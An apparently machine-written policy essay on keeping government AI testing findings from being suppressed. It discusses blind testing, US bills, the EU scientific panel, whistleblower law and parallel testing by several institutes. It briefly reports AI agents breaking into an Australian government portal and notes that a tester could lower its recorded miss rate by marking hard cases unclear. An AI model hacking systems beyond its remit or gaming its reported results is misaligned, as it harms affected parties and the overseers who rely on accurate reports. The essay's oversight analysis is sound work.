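The Houston Forensic Science Center (2015) began mixing blind samples into its ordinary toxicology casework. It said that until then, analysts in nearly every American forensic laboratory had known when they were being tested. The city had set up the centre as an independent corporation, which took over the police department's crime laboratory in 2014. The centre's quality division runs the tests, rather than the analysts' own section.

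*Solving Daubert's Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing* reports that the programme later expanded to six disciplines, and presents it as a way to measure the laboratory's real error rates. American judges may consider such rates when deciding whether to admit expert evidence.

From 2015 to 2018 the quality division submitted 973 blind samples. Analysts completed 901 of them and recognised only 51 as tests. The laboratory judged all 901 results satisfactory. If the samples were as difficult as real casework, this suggests that fewer than about 1 in 300 cases produce unsatisfactory results, though the rate could be higher in a particular discipline.

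A result can be satisfactory without being a correct answer. The laboratory ran 51 blind firearms cases between December 2015 and June 2021 and recorded no unsatisfactory results. But when two items definitely did or didn't come from the same gun, examiners called the comparison inconclusive about 40% of the time. Some of the evidence may have been too poor for a firmer answer. An examiner can also choose "inconclusive" for fear of making a mistake, and a laboratory that counts only wrong answers won't detect that.

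An AI tester could lower its recorded miss rate in the same way, by marking awkward cases as unclear, so it should publish the number of unclear results alongside the misses.

### What an AI testing agency could copy

The factories in Gujarat wanted to hide violations, while the board helped design a system that would reveal more of them. The experiment changed the auditors' incentives, but its design relied on a regulator that wanted the truth. Some proposals would license private auditors of AI companies, and the experiment's safeguards would transfer most easily to them.

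The Gujarat reforms are a weaker protection when the pressure comes from the agency's own leaders. GSA's testers, for example, criticized Grok, but the agency kept selling it. Randomly assigning those testers or paying them from a separate fund wouldn't have made the agency's leaders act on the report or show it to customers.

An agency under such pressure could still adapt parts of the design. If a legislature fixed its testing budget for several years, a minister would find it harder to punish an unwelcome result with a budget cut. This would give the agency some of the independence that the central fund gave auditors in Gujarat. An outside laboratory could also repeat a random sample of the agency's tests. It would need the same version of the model with the same safeguards, and enough trials to allow for chance.

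The results of these rechecks would have to go to someone besides the agency's director. At the end of the experiment's first year, Gujarat's board received only summaries of the auditors' accuracy, without the detail it needed to penalise particular plants. A director who wants to hide a high miss rate could file such a summary away with the original report. Sending the results to a legislative committee or an inspector general at the same time as the director would make that harder.

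The agency also shouldn't choose or pay the laboratory that checks it. If the agency could switch laboratories the next year, the laboratory would have the same reason to be lenient as Gujarat's auditors had when the factories hired them.

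## Laws and proposals to protect AI evaluators' findings

No statute requires the US government's AI testing centre to publish its results, or even to exist, whereas factories in Gujarat submitted audits because a court had ordered them to. FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* points out that the executive branch set up the centre without a vote in Congress. The officials who wanted its reports to stop in June 2026 therefore needed only to give an instruction.

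The remedies proposed by members of Congress were all still bills or drafts in December 2026. Any that don't pass by 3 January 2027 lapse with the current Congress, so most will have to start again in the next one, probably with different terms. Democrats will control both chambers of that Congress. *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (Johnson, 2026) reports that House Democrats plan to push for new rules on AI, while Republicans complain that the government isn't enforcing existing laws.

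### A statute and a budget

An administration can stop unwelcome findings by closing the body that produces them or cutting its funding. The AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363) would make that harder by establishing the centre in law. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on 18 June 2026 with co-sponsors from both parties, according to AIP's *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026). The House Science Committee approved it 29 to 0 a week later. As of 17 September, it hadn't reached the House floor, and Obernolte hoped to combine it with related bills for a vote in December (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

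The House Science Committee's draft *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) would require the centre's director to evaluate advanced AI systems from both the United States and hostile countries. It would authorise $20 million a year, though Congress would still have to vote the money each year. Transformer calculates that the centre has roughly $15 million this year, including half of a two-year loan. The centre's legal basis would expire after five years. Obernolte offered an amendment to raise the $20 million to $100 million but withdrew it, because House rules don't let a bill exceed a ceiling that the appropriations committee sets.

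The bill would do much less to protect the centre's findings. The commerce secretary would appoint the director, and nothing in the draft limits the secretary's power to dismiss one. The director "may" publish an evaluation if he or she thinks it appropriate. An order like the one in June would not violate that clause, because a director who wanted to keep the job could decide that no evaluation was appropriate to publish.

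Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that the bill would let the centre do what it already does, "maybe a little bit better". Its supporters can reply that a permanent body attracts better staff, and that a congressional committee could ask whether the centre had met a legal duty to test American models. The White House also supports a statute, but its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told a House panel that the centre should focus on technical standards (MeriTalk). If the centre did very little testing as a result, it would have few findings to suppress.

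The Senate counterpart is the Future of AI Innovation Act. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center* lists two Democrats and two Republicans as sponsors and reports that an earlier version passed committee in 2024.

### Moving the centre out of NIST

Under the draft of H.R. 9363, the commerce secretary "may" study moving the centre out of NIST, either to another part of the department or into an agency of its own. The secretary has to show Congress the study only if one is done. Transformer reports that the bill "calls for" the study, which is stronger than the draft's wording.

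The Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft that Obernolte and the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan released on 4 June, would move the centre out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department. The centre would get $100 million a year until 2029 and would license private auditors. Some lawmakers have discussed putting it in the Department of Energy, War or State instead, because Commerce's mission of promoting economic growth could conflict with safety.

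Moving the evaluators out of NIST might not remove the conflict of interest. The Energy Department would also be judging its partners, since it has a supercomputing agreement with AI companies, and the War Department is a customer of AI companies. A separate agency within Commerce would have one fewer layer of management between its director and the secretary. That would help if NIST's managers were withholding findings, but the June order came from the White House. When Congress took nuclear regulation away from the body that promoted reactors, secrecy declined more than pressure did.

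### Investigation boards

Findings can also go unreported when companies and agencies investigate their own failures. OpenAI learned in August 2026 that its agents had broken into an Australian government statistics portal in June, but Australia's prime minister said the company first told his government on 10 September, in a message to a general inbox (Johnson (2026), in *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*).

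Two bills would assign investigations to outside boards. The ROOT CAUSE Act, introduced on 18 November by Morgan Luttrell, a Texas Republican, and Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, would set up a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board. A September Senate bill from Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, would set up a Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations. Neither board could regulate anyone or assign legal liability, on the theory that people speak more freely to an investigator who can't punish them.

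The model for such boards is the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American plane crashes. It began as part of the Department of Transportation, but Congress made it independent in 1974, reasoning that an investigator who may have to criticise a government agency must be completely separate from it.

| | NTSB | Markey's board | ROOT CAUSE board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home | Independent agency | Independent, but coordinates with the commerce secretary | Inside CISA, which is part of DHS |
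| Members | Five, confirmed by the Senate, at most three from one party | The same | Rules on membership and conflicts of interest |
| Starting an investigation | Law requires one for many accidents | Major incidents and near misses | Majority vote, under published criteria |
| Reports | Public | Public | Regular congressional oversight |

Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents* and ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe* describe the ROOT CAUSE board's terms. The ExecutiveGov article adds that Markey's board would have to publish its findings.

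DHS's recent treatment of its Cyber Safety Review Board, made up of officials and industry experts, is a reason to worry about putting another board inside the department. In *A Bill to Establish the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2023), DHS asked Congress to put the board into law, but Congress didn't. DHS dismissed the members in January 2025, while they were investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign against American phone companies. Four Democratic senators later asked Secretary Kristi Noem to bring the board back (ExecutiveGov's *Senators Call for Reestablishment of Cyber Attack Investigation Group*). A statute would at least stop a secretary from abolishing the new board, though the secretary could still deny it staff.

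Markey's board would have subpoena power. At a 2024 Senate hearing on the old board, Trey Herr of the Atlantic Council argued that investigators need this power when companies have a profit motive for protecting information (The Washington Times (2024)).

Investigators arrive after something has gone wrong, so neither board would protect an ordinary test result that a director withheld. Markey's could come closer, because it would also examine gaps in government oversight. If a government tester had missed a dangerous flaw, or found it and told nobody, the board could ask why. A new board could also copy the NTSB's power to require a reply to its recommendations. The transportation secretary has 90 days to accept an NTSB recommendation or refuse it in writing, with reasons.

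### Private auditors and embedded evaluators

Someone outside government might measure what a government body doesn't, or what it loses the money to measure. Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of frontier models, according to Mondaq's *AI* (2026).

In Illinois the company chooses and pays its auditor, as Gujarat's factories used to. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, expects auditors to compete over who can cause their clients the least trouble, restrained only by the distant threat of a lawsuit. The law requires auditors to be competent and follow generally accepted standards, but gives no state agency explicit power to define either. Bullock thinks a state government lacks the capacity to run a complicated auditing programme for companies based elsewhere, so he doesn't blame the drafters.

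California legislators have tried to regulate the auditors themselves. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models, and given certified developers a defence against some lawsuits. This defence would attract companies to the scheme, but it would also make a lenient certifier more valuable to them. AB 1405, a more modest bill, would require AI auditors to enrol on a public register, where people could report misconduct. Neither bill had become law by the end of 2025.

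The Great American AI Act would have the testing centre license "independent verification organisations" to audit AI companies. The centre's rules would cover conflicts of interest, who funds the auditors, minimum standards for an audit and when an auditor loses its licence. Good rules could prevent much of what Bullock fears in Illinois. But a developer that hired a licensed auditor and opened its records might not have to act on the results. Bullock also doubts that the present commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, would prioritise the scheme.

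Most of the opposition to the draft has been about its three-year override of state laws on the development of AI models, possibly including many laws unrelated to catastrophic risk. A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Bullock calls it the best federal framework anyone has proposed, but opposes passing it as written.

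Obernolte moved the safety provisions to a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), on 23 July. It keeps the auditors and would require companies to report serious incidents within 72 hours, down from 15 days in the earlier draft. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a LessWrong article, the GAO would also report each year on whether the auditors were still independent of the companies they audit. These reports might catch the slow collusion that the Gujarat researchers worried about.

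By 1 December Trahan was rewriting the bill, perhaps without Obernolte, who hadn't agreed to her changes. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that the new version would override only weaker state laws. It would also require audits when companies use AI systems to build new models with little human involvement.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay from September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding outside evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said he would match the commitment. Evaluators working inside a company may see problems they would miss with only two weeks and a test account. But AI companies have so far controlled the scope, terms and length of outside evaluations, and a pledge leaves them free to keep doing so. Evaluators who might not be invited back therefore have a reason to soften their findings.

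None of these auditors would replace a government tester, because they would check companies and most of the findings at risk of suppression belong to agencies. They could still make it harder for an agency to keep its findings hidden, because a legislator who has read a private audit knows what to ask the agency about.

### The EU's scientific panel

A finding can also go unreported because the expert who has it needs permission to pass it on. The EU's AI Act, which is in force, addresses this by creating a scientific panel of experts who must be independent of AI providers, declare their interests publicly and take no instructions from anyone. If the panel has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, it can send the AI Office a "qualified alert", which must describe the facts and give reasons.

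None of the American proposals described here gives anyone a comparable right. Dutch officials could claim that nobody had warned ministers, who never received Sandra Palmen's memo, but officials at the AI Office couldn't later make that claim about themselves.

The panel has less power once it has sent the alert. The Commission may then demand documents or evaluate the model, but it doesn't have to. The article that provides for these alerts doesn't require anyone to publish them. The panel also has to ask the Commission to demand information from a company, so an expert who suspects the Commission of being lenient with that company must rely on the Commission to get the evidence.

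The experts may also lack independence, since many people who understand frontier models have worked for the companies that make them or hope to. Public declarations of interest reduce that problem but don't solve it. Excluding everyone with industry ties would probably leave a panel that companies could easily mislead.

### Whistleblowers in companies and in government

Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which is still a bill, is the best-known proposal to protect people who speak up about AI, but it wouldn't help a government tester much. According to Bullock, it would protect employees of AI companies who tell the appropriate agency about a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if the company has broken no law. He considers that essential because a company could create a serious danger legally. The whistleblower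 section of the Great American AI Act covers only people who report violations of federal law, and state laws already protect them. Trahan's office has said it may change the section.

Staff at the US testing centre depend on the Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989, which protects most federal civil servants who report a breach of the law, gross mismanagement or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. In 2012 Congress extended the protection to reports of censorship, which it defined as efforts to distort, misrepresent or suppress research, analysis or technical information.

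The 2012 amendment applies only if the employee reasonably believes that the censorship is causing, or will cause, one of the harms on the older list. A tester whose director suppressed a 60% miss rate for dangerous requests could make a good case. It would be much harder for a tester whose alignment paper had spent nine months in review, because a delay to one paper creates no particular danger.

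Protection also depends on whom the employee tells. If the information is classified, or a statute specifically forbids its disclosure, the law protects reports to certain officials, such as an inspector general, but not to a journalist. *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean*, decided by the Supreme Court in 2015, involved an air marshal, Robert MacLean, who had told a reporter that TSA was cutting the number of marshals on overnight flights. TSA's regulations forbade the disclosure, but the court held that the prohibition had to come from a statute and that no statute prohibited it.

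The confidentiality clause in H.R. 9363 would create a statutory ban on disclosure for AI, under which information that a developer gives the centre "may not be made public" without the developer's consent. An employee who described a company's unreleased model to a reporter would probably lose the protection that MacLean had. The clause is reasonable because companies submit their models voluntarily and wouldn't do so if staff could publish their secrets. But it makes a confidential route for reporting findings more important, and the bill doesn't create one. Adding a sentence to confirm that staff may take any finding to the inspector general or to the two congressional committees that oversee the centre wouldn't harm companies.

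### Scientific integrity rules after 2025

Instead of hiding a result, officials can change the definition of what counts as one. Scientific integrity policies are meant to prevent this by barring political appointees from altering or withholding research for political reasons. Under President Biden, agencies strengthened these policies and appointed officials to enforce them.

On 23 May 2025, President Trump replaced that system with Executive Order 14303, *Restoring Gold Standard Science*. Among other things, it requires federal science to be reproducible, transparent, open about error and uncertainty, and willing to accept negative results. Until agencies wrote new policies, they had to return to those in place before Biden took office. Each agency head also had to put a senior political appointee in charge of handling alleged violations.

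Many scientists would accept every item on the order's list, and a tester could cite it to support publishing a miss rate, which is a measure of error. The order's defenders say that too much published research can't be reproduced and that public trust has suffered. The order changed who decides whether a finding meets the standard. If an appointee blocks a report for political reasons, the complaint may now go to another appointee whom the same agency head chose.

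The order's critics think agencies have already misused it. Gehrke and Pacenza (2026), in *A Year in, the Trump Administration is Exercising “Gold Standard” Suppression*, report that the US climate agency cited the order when it shut its main public website on climate science, without explaining what the site had got wrong. They also quote an Environmental Protection Agency memo under which research "must be supported by appropriate political leadership". Both work for an environmental group that campaigns against such removals, and none of their cases involves AI, but the memo plainly lets political appointees decide which questions scientists ask.

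AI test results would be easy to attack on these grounds. Companies update their models every few weeks, so another laboratory may be unable to repeat a test on the version that failed it, and an appointee could truthfully call the result irreproducible. The centre could protect itself by keeping a copy of each model it tests, if the company allowed it, or by having a second team repeat the important tests before the model changes.

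### Fixed dates, registered tests and classified annexes

A legal duty to publish is the most direct way to stop a director from delaying or withholding a report. None of the American bills for the testing centre includes such a duty for its evaluations. H.R. 9363 would require the centre to publish its standards and guidelines, but would let the director decide whether to publish its evaluations.

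Governments already publish other statistics that may embarrass them on fixed dates. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics announces the dates of its employment reports well in advance, so a president who delayed a bad one would attract attention. On 1 August 2025 it published weak figures on schedule, and President Trump dismissed its commissioner within hours. Her successor knows that the fixed date, though it protected the figures, did not protect the commissioner.

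Advance registration addresses the earlier problem that outsiders don't know a result exists. Since 2007, American law has required researchers to register many clinical trials and report the results, usually within a year of finishing. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre checked more than 4,000 of these trials for a 2020 paper in *The Lancet*. Only 41% had reported on time, and 64% had reported at all. The law allowed fines of more than $10,000 a day, but the government hadn't collected any. An unenforced duty to report will therefore leave many findings unpublished. But the researchers could count the missing results only because the register existed, and nobody can do that for AI evaluations.

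Registering a test before a launch would reveal that a company has a new model, which the company would want to keep secret. A sealed entry could keep the model secret until then. The centre would record the model, the question and the date when the result is due, and open the entry when the product goes on sale. The centre could also record what will count as a failure, which would stop officials from redefining awkward cases later.

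Some results would still be too dangerous to publish. In intelligence matters, Congress often asks for a public report with a classified annex. A public report on AI could give the miss rate, with the prompts that got through listed in the annex. The confidentiality clause in H.R. 9363 forbids making a developer's information public but not giving it to a committee, so an annex wouldn't require changing the clause.

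Probably the best argument against a publication duty is that companies might respond by sending fewer models, since testing is voluntary. Compulsory testing would address this, and some legislators want it. In July, Mark Warner, a Democratic senator from Virginia, drafted a bill for an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board and testing before public release (Sen. Warner's office (2026)). In October, Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds, from different parties, urged the administration to mandate safety standards and independent testing (Johnson (2026), *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*). Until testing is compulsory, a publication duty could start with models already on sale. Companies can't easily stop the government from testing those, as the GAO's covert tests showed.

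### Parallel testing in several countries

The American government gains less by hiding a test result if Britain tests the same model. H.R. 9363 would let the centre share information and exchange staff with similar institutes abroad, except those in hostile countries. The Great American AI Act would have two agencies build coalitions with friendly governments, mainly to agree on standards and promote American ones.

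If three institutes tested the same model and each had a 50% chance of suppressing a bad result, all three would suppress it only one time in eight, provided they decided independently. But their decisions wouldn't be fully independent, because they all rely on the same few companies for access to models. A government can also delay or prevent duplicate tests, as when the White House reportedly asked companies to hold new models back from British testers.

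Parallel testing also lets institutes estimate how much they miss without planting any violations, an advantage its supporters seldom mention. Ecologists use the same method to count fish. They mark and release one catch, then see how many fish in the next catch have marks.

Suppose the American institute finds 40 flaws in a model and the British one finds 30, and 12 flaws are on both lists. The American testers found 12 of the 30 flaws that the British testers found, or 40%. If that is typical, their 40 flaws are 40% of the total, so the model has about

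40 × 30 / 12 = 100

flaws. The American institute missed 60 of them and the British one missed 70. With so few flaws, the estimate is rough. The 95% interval for the American miss rate runs from about 42% to 78%.

The method also assumes that a flaw one institute finds is no easier than any other for the second institute to find. In practice both will find the obvious flaws, which makes the overlap too large and the estimated miss rate too low. The institutes would have to work separately and then exchange complete lists. The joint evaluations they have published so far can't be used this way because both teams work together on them.

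### Independence against influence

Most of these designs would give politicians less control over findings they might want to suppress. This has two drawbacks, one practical and one of principle.

A practical risk of making evaluators independent is that politicians may stop listening to them. According to Transformer, the American centre seems to have tested Anthropic's Fable 5 days before the government forced it off the market in June, but the test had little influence on that decision. A centre outside the Commerce Department might have had even less. UK AISI is more influential partly because its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister. H.R. 9363 takes the British approach by having the evaluation body's director attend White House meetings on AI policy and allowing the director to send assessments directly to the National Security Council. This would make it harder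 for a commerce secretary to keep a finding from the White House, but it wouldn't stop the White House from withholding the finding from everyone else.

The objection in principle is that nobody elects the testers. They choose which dangers to measure and how to describe them, and an alarming report a week before a vote could change the law. If the report is wrong, voters can't remove the testers. Chief Justice Roberts relied on a similar argument when the Supreme Court let presidents dismiss the heads of independent agencies. Supporters of independence can answer that voters can't judge a minister's decision without knowing what the minister knew. A president can release a model despite a bad test result and defend the decision in public without having the power to hide the result.

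This answer works well for results but less well for choosing what to test. Budgets are limited, so elected ministers should be able to decide that the government will study cyberattacks rather than bias. But that choice can also spare ministers embarrassing results, as with the UK institute's narrower remit. A published list of what the agency has been told not to study would at least let others see the gap.

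The Supreme Court's decision also affects which designs are worth adopting in the United States. Markey's board relies on Senate-confirmed members with five-year terms, whom a president can probably now dismiss. President Trump had already dismissed a member of the NTSB in May 2025. A duty to publish by a certain date, or to send each result to Congress and the director on the same day, depends less on who runs the agency. Congress would have to specify who can sue to enforce such a duty, because courts don't let just anyone sue.

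### Who would report the miss rate?

None of the provisions described here requires a government agency to measure or report its own miss rate. Several come close.

| Design | Nearest provision | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security and Innovation Act | Yearly report to Congress on the "metrics" used to judge the centre | The commerce secretary decides what they are |
| FRONTIER Act | GAO report on whether auditors are independent | An independent auditor can still miss most violations |
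| Great American AI Act | Minimum standards for private audits | They would apply to the auditors and not to the centre |
| Markey's board | Investigates near misses and gaps in oversight | It looks at particular failures, so it can't give a rate |
| Gold standard science order | Science must be open about error | An appointee decides what that requires |
| EU scientific panel | Alerts about dangerous models | Alerts concern the models and not the tests |

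The omission may be an oversight, because drafters of AI bills mostly worry about companies that hide dangers and see the government tester as the solution. It could also be deliberate, since a legislator who wants to create an agency has little reason to include a provision that could embarrass it.

Adding this reporting duty to H.R. 9363 would take a few lines. The bill already requires the commerce secretary to report to two committees every year on the centre's budget and goals. That report could also include the number of flaws outsiders had planted in the centre's tests, and how many its staff caught, missed or marked as unclear. With 200 planted flaws, a miss rate of 60% would have a margin of error of about seven percentage points. The GAO could prepare the flaws, because it answers to Congress and has already run covert tests of four AI products.
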